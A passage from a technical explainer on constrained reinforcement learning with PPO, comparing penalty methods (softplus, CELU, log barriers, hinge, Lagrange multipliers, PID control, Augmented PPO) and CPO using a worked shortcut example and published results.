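They also describe an adaptive coefficient χ that starts low. Like a Lagrange multiplier, it rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. But χ appears only in the linear penalty that softplus replaces, and the paper's final objective adds the softplus terms without it. The omission matters because the slope of softplus never exceeds 1. In the shortcut example, the reward rises by 4 per unit of p, so the objective as printed leads to p = 1. Milosevic and colleagues' P2BPO agents ended training with costs too high to fit on their chart,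 and they too suspect the missing coefficient.

Dey and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the softplus problem and the constrained problem differ by at most m·ln(2)/β, but the proof covers only one direction. It limits how much worse the softplus optimum can score, but not how far its policy may exceed the budget. In the shortcut example, the bound holds even though the agent always takes the shortcut.

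Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, went a step further in 2025. Their method, IP3O, pays the agent a bonus for staying within the budget and turns the bonus gradually into a penalty as the cost rises. It multiplies the following function by a factor η and adds the product to PPO's loss:

- CELU(x) = x, if x is zero or more
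- CELU(x) = α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

A negative penalty is a bonus. Before it is multiplied by η, the bonus can never exceed α, and it grows very little once the agent is well inside the budget. Hazra and colleagues chose this shape because a bonus that kept growing could outweigh the reward. In their example, a robot must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus for avoiding water were too large, the robot would stay well clear of the pond and never reach the rock.

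Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O keeps the solution of the constrained problem whenever η is at least λ*. The shortcut example contradicts this. For any η above 4, the best choice is

p = 0.25 − α · ln(η/4)

as long as this is not negative. With η = 5 and α = 0.1, that gives p = 0.228, because the bonus makes it worthwhile to leave part of the budget unused. Their own error bound has the same form as the one for P3O, plus a term for the bonus that grows with α. The bias may be small in practice. On a budget of 25 with α = 0.5, a factor η five times too large would leave about 0.8 of a unit unused, provided that costs enter the formula without rescaling.

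Hazra and colleagues criticise both P3O and IPO for applying penalties only after a violation. This largely fits P3O, although its hinge penalty also responds to predicted violations. It doesn't fit IPO, whose barrier penalty operates only while the cost is below the limit.

### A barrier that continues past the limit

A barrier can accept any starting policy if something replaces the logarithm near the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use an extended barrier with a single parameter τ:

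- φ(x) = −ln(−x)/τ, if x is at most −1/τ²
- φ(x) = τx − ln(1/τ²)/τ + 1/τ, otherwise

The first line is IPO's barrier. Just before the limit, where the barrier's slope reaches τ, the penalty becomes linear and keeps that slope past the limit. The penalty is therefore finite for every policy, including one that starts above the limit.

In the shortcut example, this gives p = 0.25 − 1/(4τ) for any τ above 4, the same as IPO. Below 4, the straight line is too shallow to offset the reward, so the best choice is p = 1. The extension therefore reintroduces the hinge's weakness, because the designer must again choose a parameter larger than the unknown λ*. Yang and colleagues found that a larger τ increased both reward and cost, as the formula suggests.

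The table shows the best p in the shortcut example for each penalty when the cost limit is 0.25. The weight is λ, κ, χ, η, t or τ, depending on the method. The P2BPO row includes the coefficient χ that the printed objective omits.

| Penalty | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge (P3O) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, β = 10 (P2BPO) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
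| CELU, α = 0.1 (IP3O) | 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Log barrier (IPO) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Extended log barrier | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

At a weight of 3, only IPO's barrier keeps the cost within the limit. A weight of 5 is also too low for softplus, even though it exceeds λ*, because the penalty's slope at the limit is only half the weight. At high weights, the two smoothed penalties leave more of the budget unused than the barriers do.

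Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring near the limit. It grows with the size of an action's cost advantage relative to the remaining budget, and a gate switches it off for policies far from the limit. The formula ignores the sign of the cost advantage, so a very costly action can receive as large a bonus as a very cautious one. In the preprint, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards lower cost, but their formula omits this condition. The preprint's gate also stays open however far the policy exceeds the budget, while the published version closes it when the policy is far from the limit on either side.

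The bonus also appears in the published theorem, which bounds the gap between the method's optimal value and the constrained optimum by m/τ plus the largest possible bonus. Another of the paper's propositions is too strong. It states that the method's total violation is always smaller than that of Lagrangian methods, by an amount that grows without limit. But a Lagrangian agent that starts with a large multiplier may never exceed the budget, in which case its total violation is zero.

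This method uses a soft penalty, but it limits each update by capping the distance between policies, as TRPO does, so it is not a version of PPO. It also needs the same computationally heavy matrix calculation as TRPO. The extended barrier would work equally well in PPO's loss.

### A limit that recedes: C3PO

All of these penalties keep a fixed position relative to the cost limit, but Milosevic and colleagues propose one that moves during training. They argue that an agent that reaches its cost limit early in training may get stuck there with a policy that complies but earns little reward. They want the agent to approach the limit gradually along the central path, which in optimisation theory is the route that a barrier method traces as its barrier weakens.

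Their method, C3PO, keeps the hinge but moves the point at which it switches on. If b is the unused budget, d − J_C, the penalty is

κ · max( 0, predicted rise in cost − min(b, u·b) )

where u is a fraction between 0 and 1. An agent within its budget may use only the fraction u of what remains in each update before the hinge switches on. Since b shrinks as the agent approaches the limit, so does the permitted rise. For an agent over budget, b is negative, the minimum selects b, and the penalty is the same as P3O's. Setting u = 1 gives P3O everywhere.

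Suppose the agent in the shortcut example is at p = 0.15, so b = 0.10. With κ above 4, a single P3O update can take it to 0.25. C3PO with u = 0.05, the value Milosevic and colleagues used, stops at 0.155. The next update stops just below 0.16, and the agent needs 14 updates to halve its distance from the limit. It keeps approaching p = 0.25, so the early penalty leaves no permanent bias, unlike IPO's barrier.

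The matching theorem shows that, when an update raises cost, a suitable u makes the moving hinge equivalent to a barrier that recedes in this way. Experiments and a geometric argument support the claim that a gradual approach leads to better policies, but there is no proof for neural networks. In the shortcut example, a gradual approach cannot change the final policy, because a straight line has no poor local solutions.

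### Scaling the correction: CSPO

The same change in cost can require a large change to the policy network at one point in training and a tiny one at another. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, take this into account. Their loss combines PPO's clipped reward term with two cost terms:

L = L_R + λx + (α/2) · s · max(0, x)²

The first cost term has a learned Lagrange multiplier λ. The second is a squared hinge scaled by s = 1/(‖∇x‖² + a small constant), where ‖∇x‖ measures how quickly the predicted cost changes with the network's parameters.

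The scaling is based on the shortest step that would bring the cost back to the limit if the cost were linear in the parameters. This step has length x/‖∇x‖, where x is the excess cost, so it is shorter when the cost is more sensitive to the parameters. The squared hinge produces a step in the same direction with α times this length, so α = 0.5 is meant to remove half the excess. The algorithm calculates s at the start of each update and keeps it constant until the next.

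A squared hinge is too weak to enforce the limit alone. Its slope is zero at the limit and grows with the excess, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that such penalties become exact only as their weight goes to infinity. CSPO uses the multiplier λ to enforce the limit and the squared hinge to compensate when λ is still too low. The combined weight on cost is λ + αs·max(0, x).

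Suppose p itself is the parameter that training adjusts, so that s is about 1, and let α = 1. If λ has reached 3.9, a penalty with only that weight leads to p = 1. The squared hinge adds the 0.1 still needed to the weight when the excess reaches 0.1, so CSPO stops at p = 0.35. If λ is only 3, even the largest possible excess adds 0.75 to the weight, which is too little, and the agent still ends at p = 1.

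When the cost is within the budget, the squared hinge and its slope are both zero. Belouadah and colleagues use this to prove that CSPO's problem has the same candidate solutions as the original constrained problem, so the added term introduces no bias, unlike CELU or the log barrier.

### Is an exact penalty still soft?

P3O is still a soft method, although Zhang and colleagues describe its results as satisfying a hard constraint. The exact optimum of its objective meets the cost limit if κ is large enough, but the algorithm takes a limited number of steps towards that optimum and keeps whatever policy results. It stops updating early if the policy has moved too far, but it never rejects a policy because its cost is too high.

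Noise alone can cause violations. Suppose the agent is exactly at p = 0.25 with κ = 5 and exact advantages, but 21 out of 100 episodes happen to use the shortcut. The estimated cost is 0.21, which appears to leave 0.04 of the budget, so the best update raises p to 0.29. After a batch with 29 shortcuts, the best update lowers p to 0.21. The policy therefore keeps fluctuating around the limit and exceeds it about half the time. A larger κ does not help, because the hinge still switches off where the estimated cost meets the budget. Setting d slightly below the real limit would help, but it would reduce the reward somewhat.

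Recovery also takes time. Even with perfect estimates, an agent with κ = 5 that has reached p = 0.40 needs three updates to return to the limit, because in each update the clip reduces the credit for lowering the cost once the shortcut's probability has fallen by a fifth. The probability moves to 0.32, then 0.256, then 0.25. Until then, the agent collects its batches with policies that exceed the limit.

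Reward can also directly outweigh the penalty for exceeding the limit if κ is too small. The algorithm doesn't flag this, so the designer sees only that the cost stays above the limit.

In published results, some agents exceed the cost limit slightly and others exceed it by a lot. In a task where the agent gathers apples and avoids bombs, Zhang and colleagues report a final average cost of 0.51 for P3O against a limit of 0.5, a difference well within the noise. Milosevic and colleagues' C3PO agents finished within the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks, but averaged costs of about 38 and 53 on the other two.

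## How does a Lagrange multiplier differ from a fixed penalty?

A hinge penalty gives the constrained solution only if its weight exceeds λ*, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, and designers rarely know λ* before training. Lagrangian methods search for λ* during training. They penalise every unit of cost, as a fixed penalty does, but adjust the weight λ after each batch according to how far the measured cost is from the budget. PPO with such a weight is called PPO-Lagrangian.

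### Two alternating updates

The method starts from a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose one player picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the expected reward. If the policy is over the budget, increasing λ lowers L without limit. The player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest expected reward within the budget, which is the solution of the CMDP.

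PPO cannot train in that order, because every policy over the budget would score minus infinity. Lagrangian methods reverse it. They fix λ first, which turns the policy's problem into the fixed-penalty problem, and then look for the λ that makes the best achievable L as low as possible. In practice, the algorithm takes one step on each problem in turn:

- **Policy:** run PPO on the mixed advantage A = A_r − λA_c, using the current λ.
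- **Multiplier:** λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a step size.

The second step updates λ by gradient descent on L, whose derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. With a budget of 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

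The multiplier update can use the cost in the designer's units. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the standard version, in which J_C is the average undiscounted cost of the batch's completed episodes, even though PPO's advantages normally use discounting. This version also passes the excess cost through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. As a result, λ rises about as fast for an agent that has long been 50 over budget as for one that has long been 5 over.

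### Why code divides by 1 + λ

A large λ makes the mixed advantage large too, and an update based on it can change the policy network too much at once. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore train on

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Because 1 + λ is positive, dividing the objective by it does not change which policy scores best for a given λ, but it does make the reward and cost weights add up to 1. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8. At λ = 99, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99, whereas without the division the cost weight would be 99. The drawback is that reward has less influence on each step as λ grows.

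### RCPO: one value network in place of two

Tessler and colleagues' method, reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), also learns λ, but it subtracts the cost earlier, from the rewards themselves. In PPO, the programmer replaces each reward in the batch with r − λc, runs ordinary PPO, and then updates λ from the measured cost. Tessler and colleagues used PPO this way for their robots with a torque limit. RCPO needs only one value network, which predicts future returns, while PPO-Lagrangian usually has one for reward and another for cost.

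A single network's predictions of penalised value go out of date whenever λ changes. If the agent expects 2 units of future cost from some state, a rise in λ from 4 to 4.75 lowers the penalised value of that state by 1.5, and the network is wrong by that amount until it learns the new value. Stooke and colleagues therefore keep two networks, one for reward and one for cost. Neither network's target depends directly on λ, so the algorithm can combine their predictions using the current λ.

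### What zero duality gap promises

Reversing the order of the two choices could in principle change the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that this gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, so solving the reversed problem gives the same optimal value.

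In the shortcut example with λ = 3, the best policy always takes the shortcut, and L is 10 − 3 × 0.75 = 7.75. With λ = 5, the best policy never takes it, and L is 6 + 5 × 0.25 = 7.25. Using the best policy for each λ, L is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 7, the reward of the best policy within the budget.

The reason is that policies can be mixed. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies gets the average of their rewards and of their costs. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, even if each policy is a complicated function of the state. The argument assumes that at least one policy costs strictly less than the budget and that the agent can choose from all policies. A neural network of limited size cannot represent every policy, so a duality gap can reappear, though a flexible network should keep it small.

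A zero duality gap also means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but it does not identify a policy. In the shortcut example, all policies tie even when λ is fixed at λ* = 4.

### The shortcut example with a moving weight

Suppose α = 1, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ before every multiplier update, choosing the shortcut in a tie. At first it takes the shortcut every time. Its cost is then 0.75 above the budget, so each update raises λ by 0.75. After six updates, λ reaches 4.5.

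Now the long route scores better, so p drops to 0. The cost is 0.25 below the budget, so λ falls to 4.25 and then to 4. When λ is 4, the two routes tie and the agent takes the shortcut again, which raises λ to 4.75. Three updates with p = 0 bring it back to 4, so the cycle repeats every four updates.

Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is (10 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 7, which is the constrained optimum. But one of the four policies has a cost of four times the budget, and the other three have zero cost. A designer could get the right solution by saving all four and picking one at random for each episode, but keeping only the last policy gives either p = 0 or p = 1.

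The average comes out right because λ is a running total of past excess. Whatever the learning algorithm does, the update rule ensures that

sum of (J_C − d) over training ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / α

If λ stays bounded, the average excess of cost over the budget per update must shrink towards zero, or below it, as training continues. This result covers only the average across the whole series of policies, so any single policy can still exceed the budget. If no policy can meet the budget, λ rises without limit as training continues.

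A smaller α would not remove the cycle. With α = 0.1, λ stays closer to 4, but p still jumps between 0 and 1, and the agent's first 54 policies exceed the budget instead of its first six.

Small policy steps help. Suppose each update moves p by only 0.1 × (4 − λ), with α = 0.1. After the initial climb, p swings smoothly between 0 and about 0.5, with each full cycle taking about 63 updates. The worst policy's cost is now twice the budget rather than four times. But about half the policies are over the budget, and in this linear problem the swings never shrink.

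The oscillation in λ dies away when the trade-off between reward and cost is curved. If the best reward at cost C is 6 + 4√C, even an agent that fully re-optimises after each update of λ settles at the budget with a step size of α = 1. Near the correct weight, λ = 4, each update removes about an eighth of the remaining error in λ. The designer therefore gets the correct weight from a single training run.

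Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the conditions for a related method in which λ depends on the state. The value networks must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. All three step sizes must also shrink towards zero, but not so fast that learning stops early. Step sizes of 1/k^0.6, 1/k^0.8 and 1/k at update k would meet these conditions. Practical implementations often keep the step sizes constant, which breaks them. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier may let many policies exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

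A large initial λ or learning rate can give low reward, while smaller values can lead to constraint violations, according to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe.

### Damping the swings: PID control

In control engineering terms, the standard multiplier update is integral control, because λ adds up past differences between the cost and the budget. Stooke and colleagues used this to explain the oscillations. λ rises as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost falls well below the budget before λ has come down.

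They replaced the rule with proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a standard technique for thermostats and industrial machinery:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

- Δ = J_C − d is the current excess.
- I ← max(0, I + Δ) is the running total of the excess.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell.

The designer sets the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update, apart from the starting value of λ.

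Suppose the budget is 25 and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. If the cost has just risen from 28 to 30 and the running total of cost above the budget is 40, λ is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1. If the cost then drops to 26, the derivative term is zero and λ falls to 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.51. Integral control alone would have raised λ from 0.40 to 0.41, even though the cost was now only 1 above the budget.

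The proportional term damps the swings in p. In the small-step version of the shortcut example, setting K_P = 1 makes each swing about a sixth as large as the one before, so p soon settles at 0.25. The proportional term would not help the agent that fully re-optimises, because that agent still goes to one extreme or the other at every λ except 4.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, cost swung repeatedly under the standard multiplier at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and setting K_P = 1 damped the swings. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but it made λ jump between extremes and lowered the final reward. With a proportional term, the reward stayed high over a wide range of K_I. In one example on the same task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Stooke and colleagues chose the gains by hand,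 so these results show only that suitable gains exist for the tasks tested.

They also dealt with the scale of the reward. If rewards in the shortcut example were ten times larger and α = 1, the agent would produce 54 over-budget policies before λ passed λ*. To correct for this, they multiplied the cost part of each update by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. On a simple navigation task, training then went nearly the same way whether they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

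The gains are harder to choose when there are several constraints. In the *LOCU* (2026) experiments, only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a different controller, which estimates disturbances during training and adjusts its own settings. The paper claims stability without manual tuning, but the supporting theory requires one setting to exceed a bound that depends on how sensitive the environment is.

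### Bending the objective: Augmented PPO

The swings in the shortcut example arise because the penalised objective is a straight line. In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bent the line by adding a quadratic term to the Lagrangian. With x for the predicted excess over the budget, the loss is

L_R + (σ/2) · ( max(0, λ/σ + x)² − λ²/σ² )

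where L_R is PPO's reward loss and σ sets the strength of the quadratic term. The resulting weight on cost is

max(0, λ + σx)

The weight therefore rises with the predicted cost, even before the next multiplier update. It is above λ when the policy is over the budget and below λ when the policy is under it, but CSPO's squared hinge acts only above the budget. After each policy update, Augmented PPO sets λ to the new value of max(0, λ + σx), so σ is also the multiplier's step size.

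In the shortcut example, the best policy for a given λ is now

p = 0.25 + (4 − λ)/σ

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, an agent that fully re-optimises takes the shortcut every time for five policies, while λ climbs to 3.75. The next policy has p = 0.5, which moves λ to exactly 4, and every policy after that has p = 0.25. The same step size gave an endless cycle without the quadratic term.

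Dai and colleagues prove that the augmented and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions once σ exceeds some finite value. They also show that the violation near the optimum is roughly (λ* − λ)/σ, so a larger σ reduces the violation caused by an error in λ. But a larger σ also magnifies errors in the predicted cost, as a larger κ does in the hinge penalty.

The algorithm starts with a moderate σ and multiplies it by a constant factor whenever the deviation from the budget exceeds 1/σ. This threshold shrinks as σ grows, but the noise in the measured cost does not shrink, so noise alone can keep raising σ, and the printed algorithm sets no upper limit. The printed loss also subtracts the current excess where the derivation adds it, which is probably a typo but would matter to anyone who copied the formula.

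In a task where a simulated ant must run without going too fast, the standard multiplier lagged behind the cost and both oscillated. PID control reduced the lag, and Augmented PPO settled closest to the budget. Dai and colleagues tuned Augmented PPO for a budget of 50 on a navigation task, and it still met a budget of 25 with the same settings. On one navigation task with a budget of 25, however, its average cost was 24.3 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±19.7, so the true average could well have been over the budget.

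*PPO-EAL* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with a correction for how quickly the cost is changing, similar to PID's derivative term. Its convergence proof assumes that the errors in PPO's approximations eventually vanish.

### Learned weights against the best fixed ones

Spoor and colleagues tested whether a learned multiplier finds as good a solution as the best constant weight. They trained a simple simulated robot, which can turn and move forwards or backwards, on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym: moving around a circle, reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The cost budget was 25. For each task they tried about 25 fixed weights, with ten random seeds and 10 million time steps per run, and recorded reward and cost over the last 5 per cent of training. They defined the best fixed weight as the point where the curve of cost against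 weight crossed the budget.

Reward fell steadily as the weight rose above this value, which differed from task to task, possibly because the tasks had rewards of different sizes. A later version of the study therefore rescaled the reward and cost gradients, much as Stooke and colleagues had done. It also added four tasks in which walking or running robots incur cost for moving too fast. The best weights for a budget of 25 still ranged from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons.

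The best weights also changed with the budget, by amounts that differed between tasks. Lowering the budget to 10 raised the best weight for pushing from 0.73 to 2.24, and for buttons from 4.33 to 7.95. Among the speed tasks, raising the budget from 25 to 400 cut the hopping robot's best weight from 1.11 to 0.07, but the ant's only from 1.28 to 0.61. A designer who changes the budget therefore cannot work out the new weight from the old one.

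In the original four tasks, the learned multiplier matched the best fixed weight on the circle and goal tasks and led to more reward on the button and pushing tasks. This is a strong result, since finding the best fixed weight took about 250 training runs per task. The result for pushing is less certain because training had not fully converged.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the extra reward to the order in which the agent learns. The multiplier started at 0.001, so the agent at first pursued reward with almost no penalty. The penalty then rose and brought the agent's cost down. Agents trained with the best fixed weight learned more gradually and cautiously. The learned multiplier's advantage therefore depends on a period of unsafe behaviour early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

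*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports the same order of events in another setting, where PPO was trained to follow electricity demand while keeping temperatures within limits. Early in training, the agent followed demand closely but broke the limits. It came back within them as the multipliers grew. The learned multipliers led to fewer and smaller violations than any of the fixed weights tested.

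### What PID control gained and what it cost

Spoor and colleagues then compared the standard multiplier with a version that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. They used six seeds and longer training runs. The table gives each version's best reward within the budget and the share of time steps spent over the budget after the agent first reached the budget.

| Task | Standard: best reward | Standard: time over budget | PI control: best reward | PI control: time over budget |
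|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the budget | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PI control made λ steadier during training, but it clearly helped on only two of the four tasks. On the goal task, the agents never got within the budget. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control is not a drop-in replacement, because it adds three settings that need careful tuning.

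Their evidence against PID control is weaker because they tested only one combination of gains, K_P = K_I = 0.0001. Under their formula, λ would take a thousand updates to reach 2.5 if the agent stayed 25 over budget, which may explain the failure on the goal task. The proportional term would add only 0.0025 to λ, too little to have a damping effect. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although the two programs may scale costs differently. The steadier λ in this comparison could therefore come mostly from a slow integral term. The experiment does confirm that PID control with poor gains can perform worse than the standard update.

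The three kinds of penalty differ in what they leave to the designer and in how they treat an agent that is already within its budget:

| Method | Set by hand | Adapts during training | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Weight λ | Nothing | Every unit of cost still lowers the score by λ |
| Hinge penalty | Budget d and weight κ | Whether the penalty is on, but not its weight | No penalty unless an update would take the predicted cost over the budget |
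| Learned multiplier | Budget d, initial λ and step size α | Weight λ | Cost still lowers the score by the current λ, which falls towards zero while the agent stays under budget |

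## How hard are the limits in constrained policy optimisation?

A learned multiplier responds to a violation only after it occurs, and may need many updates to reach the right value. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead recalculates the weight on cost before each policy update. Joshua Achiam and three co-authors introduced it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general method for training neural-network policies with a guarantee of near-compliance at every update. Lagrangian methods aim for compliance only by the end of training.

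### The problem behind each update

Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the cost budget d and close to the current policy. Measuring the cost of every candidate would take a new batch of episodes each time, so CPO predicts it from the current batch. It looks for the new policy with the highest average reward advantage that meets two conditions:

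- J_C(π) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π ≤ δ

Here π is the old policy. The averages cover the states it visited and the actions the new policy would take there.

The left side of the first condition is the predicted cost of the new policy, which P3O's hinge penalty also uses. P3O penalises a policy for exceeding the budget, while CPO excludes any policy predicted to exceed it, whatever the reward. The second condition is TRPO's cap on how far the policy may move, and the policies that meet it form the trust region.

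This problem is still too difficult to solve for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies it. If x is the change in the parameters, the steps are:

1. Approximate reward and cost by straight lines. The predicted change in the reward objective is g·x and the predicted change in cost is b·x, where g and b are gradients.
2. Approximate the divergence by ½ x·Hx. The Fisher information matrix H measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters.
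3. Maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ, where c = J_C(π) − d is the current excess over the budget.

The simplified problem has a dual, which puts a price λ on cost and a price μ on policy change. For given prices, the best step is

x = (1/μ) · H⁻¹(g − λb)

CPO therefore has to find only two numbers instead of thousands. When there is one cost limit, a formula gives both. The price on cost is

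λ = max(0, (r + μc)/s), with r = b·H⁻¹g and s = b·H⁻¹b

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and the agent is exactly at its limit, so c = 0. Each unit increase in the first parameter adds 4 to the reward and 1 to the cost, while each unit increase in the second adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost, so g = (4, 3) and b = (1, 0). Then r = 4, s = 1 and λ = 4, which gives g − λb = (0, 3). The update therefore changes only the second parameter, and the agent gains reward while its cost stays at the limit.

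The direction g − λb mixes reward and cost in the same way as a Lagrangian method. But CPO computes λ from scratch at each update, so it has no multiplier step size to tune and λ does not lag behind the cost.

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it is impractical. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without calculating the inverse. CPO then uses a backtracking check to test the proposed step against the two original conditions, estimated from the batch. If the step fails, it shortens the step by a fixed factor and tests again.

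### From p = 0.2 to the limit

In the shortcut example, taking the shortcut with probability p gives an expected reward of 6 + 4p and an expected cost of p. If p is the only parameter, then g = 4, b = 1 and H = 1/(p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.2 with δ = 0.01, the trust region allows p to rise by 0.057 and the cost limit allows 0.05. CPO takes the smaller step, to p = 0.25. At the next update, the cost limit allows no increase, so p stays at 0.25. TRPO, which ignores cost, would have raised p to 0.257 and kept increasing it.

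The multiplier λ for this update is 4, the critical weight that a learned multiplier has to reach by trial and error. Larger rewards would raise λ in proportion, but the agent would still stop at 0.25. Because reward cannot outweigh the limit, CPO is a hard-constraint method for updates.

An agent that starts at p = 0.1 is further from the limit. The trust region determines its first three steps, to 0.142, 0.192 and 0.248, with λ = 0. The fourth step is the first to reach the cost limit.

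### When no permitted update exists

An agent can end up so far over its budget that no policy in the trust region would bring it back. This happens when the excess c is larger than √(2δs), the most that one update can take off the predicted cost. The two conditions then contradict each other, and CPO switches to a recovery step:

x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b

This step ignores reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows. The backtracking check follows as usual.

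In the shortcut example, an agent at p = 0.30 can return to 0.25 in one ordinary update, since the trust region allows p to fall by 0.065. At p = 0.40, the trust region allows a fall of only 0.069, less than half of the 0.15 excess. Two recovery steps reduce p to about 0.33 and then 0.26, and an ordinary update brings it to 0.25. The backtracking check would shorten the recovery steps slightly, but the agent would still need three updates, the same number as with the hinge penalty at κ = 5.

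Recovery also matters at the start of training, because an untrained policy may be over budget from the first batch.

### What the guarantee allows

Even a perfect solution to CPO's problem can exceed the budget, because the prediction uses the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and his co-authors proved a limit on the resulting error:

1. The exact change in expected cost is the average cost advantage divided by 1 − γ, provided that the average covers the states that the new policy visits.
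2. Using the old policy's states introduces an error of at most ε/(1 − γ) times the difference between the two sets of state frequencies. Here ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any single state.
3. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in the action probabilities.
4. The trust region keeps the average change in the action probabilities below √(δ/2).

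Multiplying these together gives the worst case for the new policy's cost:

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. An agent with a budget of 25 could therefore have an expected cost of 165 without contradicting the theorem. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the guarantee rules out no policy in this case. The experiments in *Constrained Policy Optimization* used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. For the same ε, the theorem then allows an expected cost about 563 above the budget, while the budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

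Smaller updates tighten the bound, but only slowly. If ε stayed at 0.1, reducing the possible excess from 140 to 1 would mean making δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice ε would shrink too, since a policy that barely changes has average advantages close to zero.

A stricter version of the update would remove the excess by adding a safety margin to the predicted cost. The margin grows with the distance the policy moves, so that a policy that starts within its budget stays there. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 1,400 times the square root of the divergence. With 5 units of unused budget, an agent could make an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged only if the divergence were at most 0.000013, about 1/800 of what CPO allows. Achiam and his co-authors judged such steps too small to be practical and replaced the margin with the trust region.

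The bound describes the worst case, and typical errors can be far smaller. But the theorem does not explain any close compliance seen in experiments. In his thesis, Achiam describes the guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction" and adds that the Safety Gym tasks later revealed CPO's limits.

### Where the limit leaks

The theorem assumes exact averages and an exact solution to each update's problem. A real training run has neither.

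Linearisation is one source of error. Suppose the policy's parameter is the logarithm of the odds of taking the shortcut, which is closer to how a neural network represents a choice. From p = 0.2, the straight-line approximation predicts that a step of 0.3125 in this parameter will lead to p = 0.25, but it leads to 0.2547. Belouadah and colleagues show that the error is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. Halving the step here would reduce the error from 0.0047 to 0.0012. The backtracking check can also catch this kind of error. If it shortened the step by a fifth, p would be 0.243, which is within the limit.

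The check cannot catch sampling error, because it uses the same batch as the proposal. As with the hinge penalty, a batch that happens to contain few shortcuts makes an agent at its limit appear to have budget left. CPO then takes a step past the limit, and the step passes the check. A larger batch reduces the problem but makes each update take longer. The original experiments used batches of 50,000 steps for the humanoid robot, or about 50 full-length episodes.

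CPO also relies on a neural network's estimates of future cost, and a setting in the advantage estimator determines how much weight later prediction errors receive. With the ant and humanoid robots, giving these errors full weight made the cost gradient appear much too large, so the algorithm took unsafe steps. Achiam et al. had to choose a lower setting by trial and error.

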